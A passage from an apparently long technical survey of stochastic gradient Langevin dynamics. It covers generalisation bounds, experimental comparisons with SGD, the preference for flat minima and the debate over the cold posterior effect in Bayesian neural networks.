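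The volume φ counts all good weights, whichever basin they are in. In the earlier example, twenty narrow wells together had twice the mass of one wide well, and here they would give a slightly better guarantee. A draw from a narrow basin gets the same guarantee as a draw from a wide one with equal loss. Maurer calls this a cooperative phenomenon. The theorem therefore supports the idea that a large total volume of good weights helps, but it does not rank two minima of the same landscape.

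Maurer answers the rescaling objection as Smith and Le did, by transforming the prior along with the coordinates.

In practice nobody can compute the bound. Maurer considers a model with a test error of 0.01 after training on 10,000 MNIST digits at β = 100,000. For the bound to explain that error, weights with a training loss below 0.001 would need to make up about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the prior, a fraction far too small to estimate by sampling from the prior. The bound also applies only to draws from the Gibbs distribution or a very close approximation, so, unlike the second-law bound, it requires the chain to have mixed.

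### Reading the bound from hotter chains

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, replace the unknown volume with quantities that a sampler can estimate. The interpolation regime is the one in which a network can fit its training data almost perfectly, even with random labels. Their main tool is an identity from statistical physics:

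KL(G‖ν) = ∫₀^β (m(γ) − m(β)) dγ

Here m(γ) is the average training loss under the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature γ. The divergence is the area between the curve of m(γ) and its final level. This area is small, and the model should generalise, if the loss falls quickly while the temperature is still high. The area is large if the loss falls only at low temperatures, as it does with random labels.

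Suppose there are 8,000 examples, and that the average loss is 0.5 until γ reaches 100 and then falls as 50/γ. At β = N, the area is about 219, or 0.027 per example. The second-law bound uses the starting loss for the whole range, which gives 0.5 × 8,000 = 4,000, or 0.5 per example. The curve also reflects the width of the landscape, because the average loss at each temperature depends on the volume of weights at each loss level.

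Maurer and colleagues combine the two approaches for a chain that has only partly converged. If a fraction q of the initial divergence from G remains at time t, their upper bound on KL(pₜ‖ν) is q times the second-law value plus (1 − q) times the area under the whole curve. The landscape therefore improves the guarantee only to the extent that the chain has mixed.

In experiments, the theory does not cover the error of the sampler. Their smallest network has 392,500 weights, and even under generous assumptions a rigorous guarantee would need a step size of about 10⁻⁷, which is impractical. They run SGLD with ordinary step sizes at a series of temperatures and correct the result with a calibration step:

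1. Train the same network on the same inputs with random labels, and measure the area in the same way.
2. Find the smallest factor that, when it multiplies this area, gives a bound of at least 0.5, the true error for random binary labels.
3. Multiply the area for the correct labels by the same factor.

The calibration factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, with 8,000 training examples each. The calibration assumes that the sampler's errors affect true and random labels in the same proportion. Maurer and colleagues sketch a justification for this only for linear regression at very low temperatures, so the calibrated number is an estimate, not a proved bound.

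With random labels, SGLD reached a training error of about 0.1 at β = 64,000, while the estimated bound stayed above 0.5. With the correct labels, the estimated bound was above the test error in every case tested, and close to it in the binary tasks. It was much looser on the full ten-class MNIST task, where it was 0.247 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.034.

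## Does SGLD generalise better than plain SGD in experiments?

Experiments are needed to tell whether SGLD or SGD ends with the lower test error, because bounds on the generalisation gap do not settle it. On image classifiers, SGLD usually gives more trustworthy probabilities than SGD and slightly higher accuracy. It is much less clear that the injected noise causes the improvement.

### What a fair comparison needs

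SGLD without the injected noise is SGD, so the cleanest comparison keeps the learning rates, minibatches, weight decay and number of steps the same and changes only the noise. Published comparisons often change other things too, and any of these can produce a difference unrelated to sampling.

Averaging is the most important of them. A sampler usually averages the predictions of many networks, whereas SGD usually produces one network. Averaging helps the negative log-likelihood (NLL) wherever the networks came from, because the NLL of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the separate predictions. In the earlier example, three draws gave an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. If that answer was right, their separate losses average 0.36, while the averaged probability of 0.75 has a loss of 0.29. Three snapshots from an SGD run with the same predictions would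 have gained just as much. A fair test compares single networks, or averages over the same number of networks.

Tuning can also favour SGLD. It has one more setting than SGD, the temperature, and at T = 0 it becomes SGD. Someone who tries many temperatures and keeps the best will rarely do worse than SGD, even if the added noise doesn't help. A fair comparison gives SGD as many trials to tune its learning rate and batch size, which set the strength of its own noise. In one experiment, Bruno and colleagues gave every optimiser 20 trials of an automatic search, but they didn't include plain SGLD.

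SGD's own noise is already large. At the ordinary settings used earlier, minibatch noise in a direction of curvature 1 has 25 times the variance of the noise that SGLD injects at T = 1, so injecting noise raises the total variance there by only 4 per cent. The injected noise is larger only in nearly flat directions. An experiment at an ordinary learning rate therefore mostly tests whether extra movement along flat directions helps. Testing whether noise helps at all requires a further run with full-batch gradients and no injected noise.

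### Results on image classifiers

The most detailed direct comparison is in *Entropy-MCMC* (Li and Zhang, 2024). Li and Zhang tested their own sampler, which seeks out flat regions, against SGD and SGLD. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They also trained the bigger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each sampler averaged the predictions of 16 snapshots. The CIFAR accuracies and NLLs are means over three runs.

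| Measure | SGD | SGLD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 94.87 | 95.47 |
| CIFAR-10 NLL | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 76.49 | 78.79 |
| CIFAR-100 NLL | 0.935 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) | 6.41 | 2.15 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.05 | 76.68 |
| ImageNet NLL | 0.960 | 0.921 |

Calibration error is the typical difference between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A network that is 90 per cent confident on a group of images and right on 87 per cent of them has an error of 3 points on that group.

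SGLD did better than SGD in every row of the table. It classified 60 more of the 10,000 test images correctly on CIFAR-10, and 230 more on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its predicted probabilities improved more than its accuracy, with an error rate 12 per cent lower than SGD's, an NLL 19 per cent lower and a calibration error nearly three quarters lower. When Li and Zhang corrupted the test images with blur, noise and similar damage, SGLD's lead in accuracy grew with the severity of the damage, from 0.2 percentage points at the mildest level to 1.2 at the most severe.

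SGLD did not clearly improve the detection of unfamiliar images. The test gives a network trained on CIFAR a mixture of CIFAR images and photographs of house numbers, and checks whether the network is less certain about the house numbers. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, SGD scored 98.30 per cent and SGLD 97.66. For CIFAR-100, SGD scored 71.96 and SGLD 72.51. An earlier version of the paper had SGLD ahead on both, by 97.84 to 96.67 and by 78.18 to 74.85. In that version, SGD's score on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, so differences of half a point on this test mean very little.

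Bruno and colleagues took the accuracies, NLLs and detection scores for SGD and SGLD in their 2026 paper from Li and Zhang, so both papers together contain only one measurement of the difference between the two methods.

### Does the injected noise explain the lead?

Averaging may explain much of SGLD's advantage. Li and Zhang say that the sampling algorithms collect the 16 snapshots, and SGD is not one of those algorithms. Bruno and colleagues describe the same averaging procedure for samplers and optimisers, but they copied the SGD row. If that row describes a single network, the table compares one network with sixteen averaged networks, and SGLD needs sixteen times as much computation for each prediction. The large gain in calibration fits this explanation, since averaging networks that disagree makes their predictions less confident.

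A smaller test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Li and Zhang ran SGD and SGLD on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. With augmentation, SGD reached 95.59 per cent accuracy and SGLD 95.64. Without it, SGD was slightly ahead, at 89.60 against 89.24. The main experiments also used augmentation, yet SGD scores 0.72 points higher in this test than in the main table, which is more than SGLD's 0.60-point lead there. So the strength of the SGD baseline matters more than the choice between the two methods.

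The temperature is another reason for doubt. At T = 1, SGLD reached only 82.89 per cent on CIFAR-10, and it needed a temperature of about 0.001 or lower to get near 95 per cent. The SGLD in the main table therefore almost certainly ran far below the posterior's temperature. At T = 0.001, the injected noise has about a thirtieth of its standard deviation at T = 1, and the preference for wide modes shrinks even more. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights and a 10 per cent difference in curvature, that preference would offset a difference of only about 0.000001 in the mean loss. A preference that weak can hardly have raised the accuracy.

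The samplers also used a cyclical step size, which makes the snapshots more varied with or without injected noise. Testing their own sampler, Li and Zhang got 95.61 per cent when they injected noise throughout each 50-epoch cycle and 95.72 per cent when they injected it only in the last ten epochs (an epoch is one pass over the data).

Even at T = 1, the minibatch noise would keep SGLD from sampling the right distribution. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. They added Gaussian noise to the gradients to imitate minibatches and measured the squared error in the average of θ², relative to the variance of θ². The table gives SGLD's error for three kinds of gradient noise.

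| Target distribution | Equal in every direction | Different for each weight | Varying from place to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched Gaussian | 0.033 | 0.184 | 0.328 |
| Curved valley | 0.005 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Funnel | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.241 |

Uneven noise made the error 6 to 17 times larger on the first two targets and had mixed effects on the funnel. Real minibatch noise is uneven in both ways. So when SGLD at an ordinary learning rate predicts better than SGD, the improvement is not evidence that the solutions the posterior favours are good.

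### Does SGLD end in flatter places than SGD?

If SGLD generalised better because it prefers wide modes, its solutions should have lower curvature than SGD's. Li and Zhang compared the curvature of the last network from each method, averaged over three runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The largest curvature was 0.092 for SGD and 0.037 for SGLD, and the fifth largest was 0.049 for SGD and 0.036 for SGLD. By this measure SGLD's solutions are flatter, mainly in the sharpest direction.

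The measure is rough. Computing the Hessian of such a network takes too much work, so Li and Zhang treated the variance of each weight's gradient as an eigenvalue. As with minibatch noise, gradient variance matches curvature only roughly, and least well in a network that fits its training examples closely. Treating each weight separately also misses curvature that involves several weights together. For example, a two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but using its diagonal would give two curvatures of 1.

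The rescaling problem also applies here. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, so doubling the weights that feed a batch normalisation layer leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them also halves their gradient and divides their measured curvature by four. A modest difference in weight size could therefore produce much of the gap between 0.092 and 0.037.

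Bruno and colleagues measured curvature more carefully. They trained ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-10 with real labelling mistakes and took the most accurate network from each method. They then computed the 50 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian itself and estimated its trace from 100 random directions. They were testing a modified sampler that penalises curvature, and it reached flatter solutions than both SGD and SGLD. Choosing networks by accuracy is reasonable for that purpose, but the result need not hold for a typical draw.

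In a two-dimensional experiment by Li and Zhang, plain SGLD failed to find the flatter of two modes when it started on the ridge between them. The landscape combined two bell curves of equal weight, a narrow one with variance 0.5 and a wide one with variance 1. Over 1,000 steps, SGD and SGLD both went to the narrow mode and stayed there. When they started nearer the wide mode, they went there instead.

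This failure is consistent with the theory. The narrow mode is exactly deep enough to make up for being narrow, so the two modes hold equal probability and a perfect sampler would spend half its time in each. The run was also too short. The Eyring–Kramers formula gives a mean crossing time of about 30 time units for this landscape, or 6,000 steps at the step size used, 0.005. A chain that has settled in either mode has about a 15 per cent chance of crossing within 1,000 steps.

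### Turning the noise up and down

Harel and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in the noise. They trained networks with SGLD at several values of β and, on two of the datasets, also with plain SGD, which has no injected noise. To get two-class problems, they split the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five. Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, and SVHN contains the house numbers mentioned above. The SVHN network had five convolutional layers and trained for 80 epochs, while the networks for the other two datasets had four hidden layers and trained for 60. The learning rate was always 0.01. The table gives training and test error in per cent.

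| β | MNIST train | MNIST test | Fashion train | Fashion test | SVHN train | SVHN test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03N | 10.74 | 11.61 | 9.99 | 10.87 | 4.41 | 6.70 |
| 0.15N | 4.97 | 4.94 | 7.65 | 8.03 | 2.51 | 4.45 |
| 0.4N | 2.81 | 3.58 | 6.35 | 7.22 | 1.82 | 3.74 |
| 0.7N | 2.02 | 2.84 | 5.67 | 6.91 | 1.46 | 3.63 |
| N | 1.62 | 2.78 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 1.24 | 3.42 |
| 2N | 0.92 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 6.72 | 0.85 | 3.71 |
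| no injected noise | 0.01 | 2.29 | 2.48 | 6.75 | not run | not run |

On MNIST, noise shrank the gap between training and test error but raised the test error. At β = N, the temperature of the true posterior, the gap was 1.16 points, compared with 2.28 without noise, while the test error was 2.78 per cent, compared with 2.29. The gap alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether noise helped.

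On Fashion-MNIST, the test error was 6.75 per cent both without noise and with noise at β = N, but the noise reduced the gap between training and test error from 4.27 points to 1.50. This made the training error a much better guide to the test error, which is useful to someone with no test data. The smaller gap is what one would expect from the theory of Harel and colleagues, since their bound limits the gap.

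Some noise may lower test error on SVHN. The lowest error, 3.42 per cent, came at β = N, and it rose to 3.71 per cent at β = 2N. The standard deviations between runs were 0.14 and 0.10 points, so the difference is probably real, but it is small, and Harel and colleagues describe the test error as almost the same from β = 0.4N to 2N. The SVHN experiments did not include a run without injected noise, so they cannot establish whether SGLD beats SGD.

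The bound was loose in the same experiments. On MNIST at β = 0.4N, it allowed a gap of 38 points, but the measured gap was 0.8 points.

Noise helped most on an artificial task. Harel and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 70-bit string was odd, using several training set sizes and many values of β. The network overfitted when β was N² or above, which means almost no noise, and generalised better when β was between about 1.5N and 12N.

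The argument for noise fits this task unusually well. There are 54,740 ways to choose three bits out of 70, so specifying the correct rule takes about 16 bits, whereas memorising the labels takes one bit per example. Noise limits the precision of the weights, and a network that has learned the rule needs far less precision than one that has memorised the labels. Learning and memorising are less distinct for photographs, where a network may need to memorise some unusual examples to classify similar ones correctly. That may be why noise helped so little on the image datasets.

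### Which kind of noise helps?

Adding noise to improve deep networks became popular before anyone had made these comparisons. In 2015 Neelakantan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the gradients of deep networks. Its variance fell during training as (1 + t)^(−0.55), with the same exponent that Welling and Teh had used for their step size. Neelakantan and colleagues chose the size of the noise by trial and did not try to match a posterior. The noise let them train a 20-layer fully connected network from a poor starting point, and it cut the error on a question-answering task by 72 per cent relative to a carefully tuned baseline.

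Most of this benefit was in optimisation, because training got stuck without noise. Better starting weights, normalisation layers and skip connections have since solved much of that problem. Tsipory and colleagues still cite experiments in which injected noise improved both optimisation and generalisation as part of their case for studying Langevin dynamics. In old experiments it is often hard to separate the two effects, since a network that fits its training data badly will also do badly on new data.

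In 2019 Zhu and colleagues tested whether noise has to resemble minibatch noise by adding different kinds of noise to full-batch gradient descent. Noise aligned with the curvature escaped sharp minima and generalised better than noise of the same total strength spread equally over all directions. This is unsurprising because, in a network with a million weights and 100 sharp directions, equal noise puts only a ten-thousandth of its variance into the sharp directions. The experimental result agrees with the escape times that Xie and colleagues derived a year later.

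Wu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the alignment of the noise matters more than the exact shape of its distribution. Full-batch gradient descent with Gaussian noise generalised about as well as SGD when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's. Both results are a problem for SGLD, which needs noise of equal strength in every direction to sample the right distribution.

Critics questioned whether minibatch noise helps, suspecting that experimenters had tuned large-batch training badly. Smith, Elsen and De tested this in 2020 with extensive tuning on several popular models. Small and moderately large batches still gave substantially better test accuracy than very large ones, even with the same number of updates, although the very large batches reached lower training losses. SGD is therefore a strong baseline partly because of its minibatch noise.

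A year later, Geiping and colleagues trained modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the full dataset at every step, adding an explicit penalty on large gradients to imitate the effect of minibatches. These networks generalised as well as ones trained with well-tuned SGD. Smith and Le's earlier, much smaller experiments had suggested something similar, because weight decay removed most of the advantage of small batches. If a penalty can replace minibatch noise, then good generalisation doesn't require a random walk, let alone one that samples the posterior.

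Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add noise at a different point in the update. They perturb the weights, compute the gradient there, and discard the perturbation before taking the step. Their noise therefore doesn't accumulate over the run as SGLD's does. It only changes the loss being optimised, by averaging it over a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

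On CIFAR-100 this lowered the test error of a small convolutional network from 69.9 to 62.4 per cent, averaged over five runs, when each example had its own perturbation. When the whole minibatch shared one, the error was 65.1 per cent. Leblanc and colleagues also tried varying the strength of the noise for each weight according to the size of its gradient. The best of these versions reached 62.1 per cent and the worst 64.6, so equal noise did nearly as well as the best of them.

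The noise has a different role here than in the work of Zhu and colleagues, so the two results only seem to conflict. To push the weights out of a sharp minimum, noise must be strong in the sharp directions. Noise that only smooths the loss can be spread evenly and still penalise those directions most, because it adds a penalty proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which they dominate. The gain on CIFAR-100 therefore supports smoothing the loss but is weak evidence for SGLD. The baseline was also poor, with 70 per cent error, far worse than the ResNet-18 above.

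The gains nearly vanished on text. Leblanc and colleagues trained small networks to sort news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment, with each document represented by weighted word frequencies. The best noise lowered the error from 8.43 to 8.32 per cent on the news and from 11.10 to 10.99 per cent on the reviews. They suggest that word frequencies already give a smooth loss, leaving little for noise to improve. These networks are very different from large language models. Language models are usually trained with the adaptive optimiser Adam, which Leblanc and colleagues also used, so a fair test of SGLD on a language model would need a similarly adaptive sampler and Adam as its baseline.

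## Does sampling at the true posterior temperature give the best predictions?

In Bayesian theory, averaging over the posterior gives the best expected predictions if the prior and the likelihood are right. In that case, T = 1 should beat every other temperature, and the posterior's trade-off between depth and width would be right. However, Li and Zhang needed a temperature of about 0.001 for SGLD to work well. Many other researchers have also had to sample from a cold posterior, a Gibbs distribution with T below 1, but they disagree about the cause.

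### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) named the pattern. They sampled the weights of two networks at many temperatures, using a variant of SGLD with momentum, preconditioning and cyclical step sizes. The networks were a ResNet-20 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with the usual data augmentation, and a small text model that classified IMDB film reviews by sentiment.

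Sampling at T = 1 gave poor results for the image classifier. Averaging 27 snapshots of it gave 88.2 per cent accuracy, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.22 per cent. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and NLL, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions beat SGD. The text model reached about 82 per cent at T = 1 and did best at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

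Earlier papers had also sampled at temperatures below 1, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced one group's temperature of 1/√N to a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

Dividing U by T has the same effect as copying every training example 1/T times and, with a Gaussian prior, multiplying the prior variance by T. At T = 0.1, 50,000 images count as 500,000. A cold posterior is therefore more concentrated than the data justify, unless the original count was too low.

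### Sampling with far more computation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed the two main approximations in such samplers by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with exact gradients and an accept-or-reject step. They used 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample from a ResNet-20 took about 70,000 gradient steps and roughly an hour, and the whole CIFAR-10 run used as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. They used 40,960 training images without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its minibatch.

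The table compares HMC at T = 1 with methods that need less computation. The last column uses damaged copies of the test images, as Li and Zhang's corruption test did. For HMC, the agreement column compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same answer as HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 70.91 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 78.80 |
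| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.49 | 91.52 | 76.99 |
| One SGD network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 71.04 |

HMC sampling at T = 1, with no cooling, beat SGD. Izmailov and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and negative log-likelihood.

SGLD also did well, finishing 0.8 points ahead of the ensemble of 50 SGD networks. This comparison is fairer than most because the ensemble averages predictions too. SGLD ran at T = 1 for 10,000 epochs per chain, while the SGD networks took 25,000 epochs in total. Every method in the table ran without data augmentation, which matters more than the choice of sampler. Wenzel and colleagues' single SGD network, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, was more accurate than all of them.

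SGLD's predictions were about as far from HMC's as the SGD ensemble's were. The average total variation distance from HMC's predicted probabilities was 0.110 for SGLD and 0.115 for the ensemble, compared with 0.074 between HMC chains. SGLD's good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it sampled the posterior. HMC is also an imperfect reference, because its chains agreed closely in their predictions but not in all their weights, and Izmailov and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that one chain jumped between isolated modes.

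On corrupted images, HMC did slightly worse than a single SGD network and about eight points worse than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to each HMC draw having a higher training loss than an SGD solution, which averaging makes up for on clean images but not on corrupted ones. They checked this on MNIST digits with heavy added noise, where SGD kept about 60 per cent accuracy and a single HMC draw at T = 1 only about 20. At T = 0.001, HMC closed the gap. Most weights also had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior, so the data had hardly constrained them. Random values in those weights may do more harm on unfamiliar inputs.

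### Does augmentation miscount the data?

Izmailov and colleagues also reran Wenzel and colleagues' own code and switched augmentation on and off. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | yes | 87.46 | 91.12 |
| Batch normalisation | no | 86.93 | 85.20 |
| Filter response normalisation | yes | 85.47 | 89.63 |
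| Filter response normalisation | no | 84.27 | 80.84 |

Cooling improved results by about four points with augmentation and worsened them by two to three points without it. Only augmentation changed, so this is strong evidence that it causes most of the benefit of cooling on CIFAR-10.

The likely reason is a counting problem. Suppose each image has K altered copies. Training draws one copy at random each time, so on average the summed loss contains

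(1/K) Σₖ loss(copy k)

for each image, which counts the image once. If the copies were K independent observations, the correct term would be the sum without 1/K, and dividing U by T = 1/K would supply it, apart from the change to the prior. In reality the copies resemble one another, so together they are worth more than one observation and fewer than K. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) analyses this case and interprets the temperature as a correction to the effective sample size, which lies between the original count and the augmented one.

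Wenzel and colleagues flipped images left to right and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of each image. The effective number of training images is then between 50,000 and 8.1 million, and the matching temperature is between 1 and 0.006. If the versions of one image are worth five separate images, the right temperature is 0.2. A network that already gives nearly the same answer for every version learns little from the extra ones, so its temperature should be closer to 1.

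The correct likelihood for an augmented image averages the predicted probabilities over its versions, whereas training averages their logarithms. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built networks with proper likelihoods for augmented data, and the cold posterior effect persisted. The wrong likelihood therefore cannot be the whole cause of the effect, though a proper likelihood that counts each image once could still undercount the evidence in the augmented data.

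The other complication is the text model, which performed better when cold although it used no augmentation. Two results from Izmailov and colleagues weaken this counterexample. They ran the published code with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent at T = 1, well above the original figure, and their HMC runs on the same task also favoured T = 1.

### Do curated labels make the likelihood wrong?

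Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, starts from how people build image datasets. The makers of CIFAR-10 told labellers to reject ambiguous pictures, and the makers of ImageNet accepted an image only when several labellers agreed. Suppose S labellers choose labels independently, each with the network's probabilities p(y|x, θ), and an image enters the dataset only if all of them agree. The probability that all S choose label y is

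p(y|x, θ)^S

Taking the logarithm multiplies the loss on that image by S, so each image counts as S observations and the best temperature should be about 1/S. The full model also needs a term for every rejected image. Datasets don't include those images, so Aitchison expects the relation to hold only roughly, as it did in his simulations.

He tested the theory on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other, curated set contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and NLL by a factor of about three on the curated set and by about 20 per cent on the random one. He augmented both sets with rotations, which may explain why cooling still had some effect on the random set but cannot explain why the effect was so much larger on the curated one.

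Aitchison also trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that had about 50 human labels each. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image and far less with all 50. This test is less informative, because 50 labels make the data part of U 50 times larger, which is very nearly what cooling does. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity and replies that Bayesian inference should use all the labels.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, raised a strong objection to curation as an explanation for the cold posterior effect. CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN are both curated, yet without augmentation T = 1 was close to optimal on both. When Noci and colleagues simulated curation, using a trained network as the labellers, the effect appeared only if they filtered the test images as well as the training images.

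This makes sense, because predictions should be more confident on a test set filtered for agreement between labellers. If a network gives an image a 0.6 probability of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog, and five labellers all agreed on its label, then the label is "cat" with probability 0.6⁵/(0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 0.88. Predictions at T = 1 that are right for ordinary images are therefore underconfident for filtered ones. Cooling corrects this, but so would applying the formula to the predictions afterwards.

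### Is the prior poor?

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from the standard Gaussian prior. A typical draw assigned nearly every photograph to the same few classes, which makes the prior implausible for an image classifier. Changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the effect was stronger in larger networks.

The prior enters U once and the data enter it N times, so a bad prior should do the most harm when N is small. Curation should give the same best temperature at every N. Noci and colleagues used this difference to separate the two explanations. They trained without augmentation on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, with the number of gradient steps fixed. Cooling helped more as the subset shrank. This is the best evidence that the prior matters, and it shows that cooling can help even without augmentation.

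However, Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances worked well at T = 1, and that three kinds of prior reached between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent accuracy on the film reviews. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also reports that priors that depend on the data seem to weaken the cold posterior effect in smaller models, but that the effect grows in larger models.

### Is the sampler inaccurate?

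Minibatch noise makes SGLD's distribution too wide, and lowering T can offset this error. In the earlier one-weight example, at a step size of 0.00004, reducing T to 0.9 restores the correct variance. At ten times that step size, SGD alone already has about the right variance, so the best temperature is zero. When a temperature below 1 gives the best predictions, the reason may therefore be only that minibatch noise made the distribution too wide at T = 1.

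Wenzel and colleagues tested this possibility. At a given temperature, the momentum in their sampler has a known distribution, so they could check the actual temperature of each part of the network. With preconditioning and cyclical steps, 2 of 132 parts fell outside the 99 per cent range, about as many as expected by chance. Without either method, 51 did. Temperatures below 1 remained best for every batch size from 32 to 256. When they extrapolated the NLL at T = 1 to an infinite number of snapshots, it was still worse than that of the cold runs.

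These checks can detect a wrong temperature, but they cannot show that a chain has explored the whole posterior. Better evidence comes from Gaussian processes, a type of model whose posterior has a closed formula. Noci and colleagues cite work on these models by Adlam and colleagues, in which cold posteriors predicted better when the model assumed more label noise than there was. Sampling errors are therefore not necessary for cold posteriors to help, though they can add to the effect.

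### Cold posteriors as a sign of underfitting

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, prove that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that another distribution over the weights would do better on both the training data and new data.

As 1/T increases, the average of U falls at a rate equal to the variance of U, which is never negative, so cooling always improves the fit to the training objective. If cooling also improves predictions on new data, the posterior at T = 1 was underfitting. This result does not identify the cause, since undercounted images, overestimated label noise and a poor prior can each make a posterior underfit, but it does make adjusting T a reasonable remedy.

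Zhang, Wu and colleagues go further and call the cold posterior fully Bayesian. Raising the predicted probabilities to the power 1/T gives numbers that don't add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a sum of 0.088 when T = 0.2. Dividing by this sum gives a valid likelihood, but the sum depends on the weights, so it has to be included in the prior. The new prior favours networks that are confident on the training inputs. For T = 1/S, the sum is the probability that Aitchison's S labellers agree.

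Wenzel and colleagues rejected an earlier claim that a simple change of likelihood turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one. Changing the prior as well makes this possible, but the resulting prior depends on which images are in the training set, so some Bayesians would not accept it as a prior.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work puts more emphasis on the approximation method. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven methods and four families of priors on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The family of prior hardly mattered. Mean-field variational methods, which fit a separate bell curve to each weight, improved markedly at lower temperatures. Groups of networks that repel one another to maintain diversity changed little with temperature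 and often matched or beat SGD. Cheng and colleagues did not test SGLD, and they chose settings by validation accuracy, which may favour colder runs.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) offers an explanation for the variational results. Treating the weights as independent can make predictions too uncertain, and a suitable temperature below 1 then makes them match the exact posterior's predictions. In this case, cooling corrects an error in the approximation, and the target is still the posterior at T = 1.

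Cooling also helps without curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies agents that learn to play simple video games while keeping a posterior over the weights of the network that scores their actions. In 50 runs at each of five temperatures, agents with colder posteriors clearly scored higher. These agents begin with little data, which fits Noci and colleagues' finding on small subsets.

In practice, researchers tune the temperature like any other setting. For example, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) samples the weights of networks that predict from tabular data, and sets the temperature and the prior separately for each method.

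### What a cold optimum means for width

In the free energy U₀ − TS, the temperature T is the weight on the entropy S, so the best T shows how much width should count against depth. A wide minimum can have only a tenth as much extra loss at T = 0.1 as at T = 1 and still be favoured over a deeper, narrower one. Bounds on the generalisation gap favour temperatures above 1, so the temperatures with the strongest guarantees often don't give the best predictions.

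Whether the benefit of cooling counts against preferring wide modes depends on why cooling helps. If it helps because the sampler undercounts augmented images, the weaker preference for width is what Bayes' theorem prescribes for a larger dataset, and the case for wide modes survives. If it helps because the prior is bad, that case is weaker. Noci and colleagues trained a small network to separate two clusters of points, for which a straight line is the best boundary. With 32 points, the posterior at T = 1 gave a more complicated boundary than the one at T = 0.01. If complicated functions take up much of the space of weights, a preference for volume can favour them.

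Cooling also pulls each draw closer to the bottom of its basin, which improves the fit even if the chain never changes basins. Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest that this is the larger effect. They trained a network with SGD, switched to their sampler for 500 epochs and then switched back. The network recovered the accuracy of ordinary SGD, so the sampler had not moved the weights into a region where SGD finds worse solutions.

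## Can the preference for wide modes be strengthened on purpose?

In ordinary SGLD, the temperature sets both how much a basin's width counts relative to its depth and how far samples lie above the bottom of the basin. Raising the temperature to favour wide basins therefore worsens the fit. Image classifiers usually predict best at temperatures so low that the preference for width almost vanishes. Several methods avoid this conflict by adding a separate preference for width, and the simplest only changes where the update adds noise.

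### Noise on the update and noise on the weights

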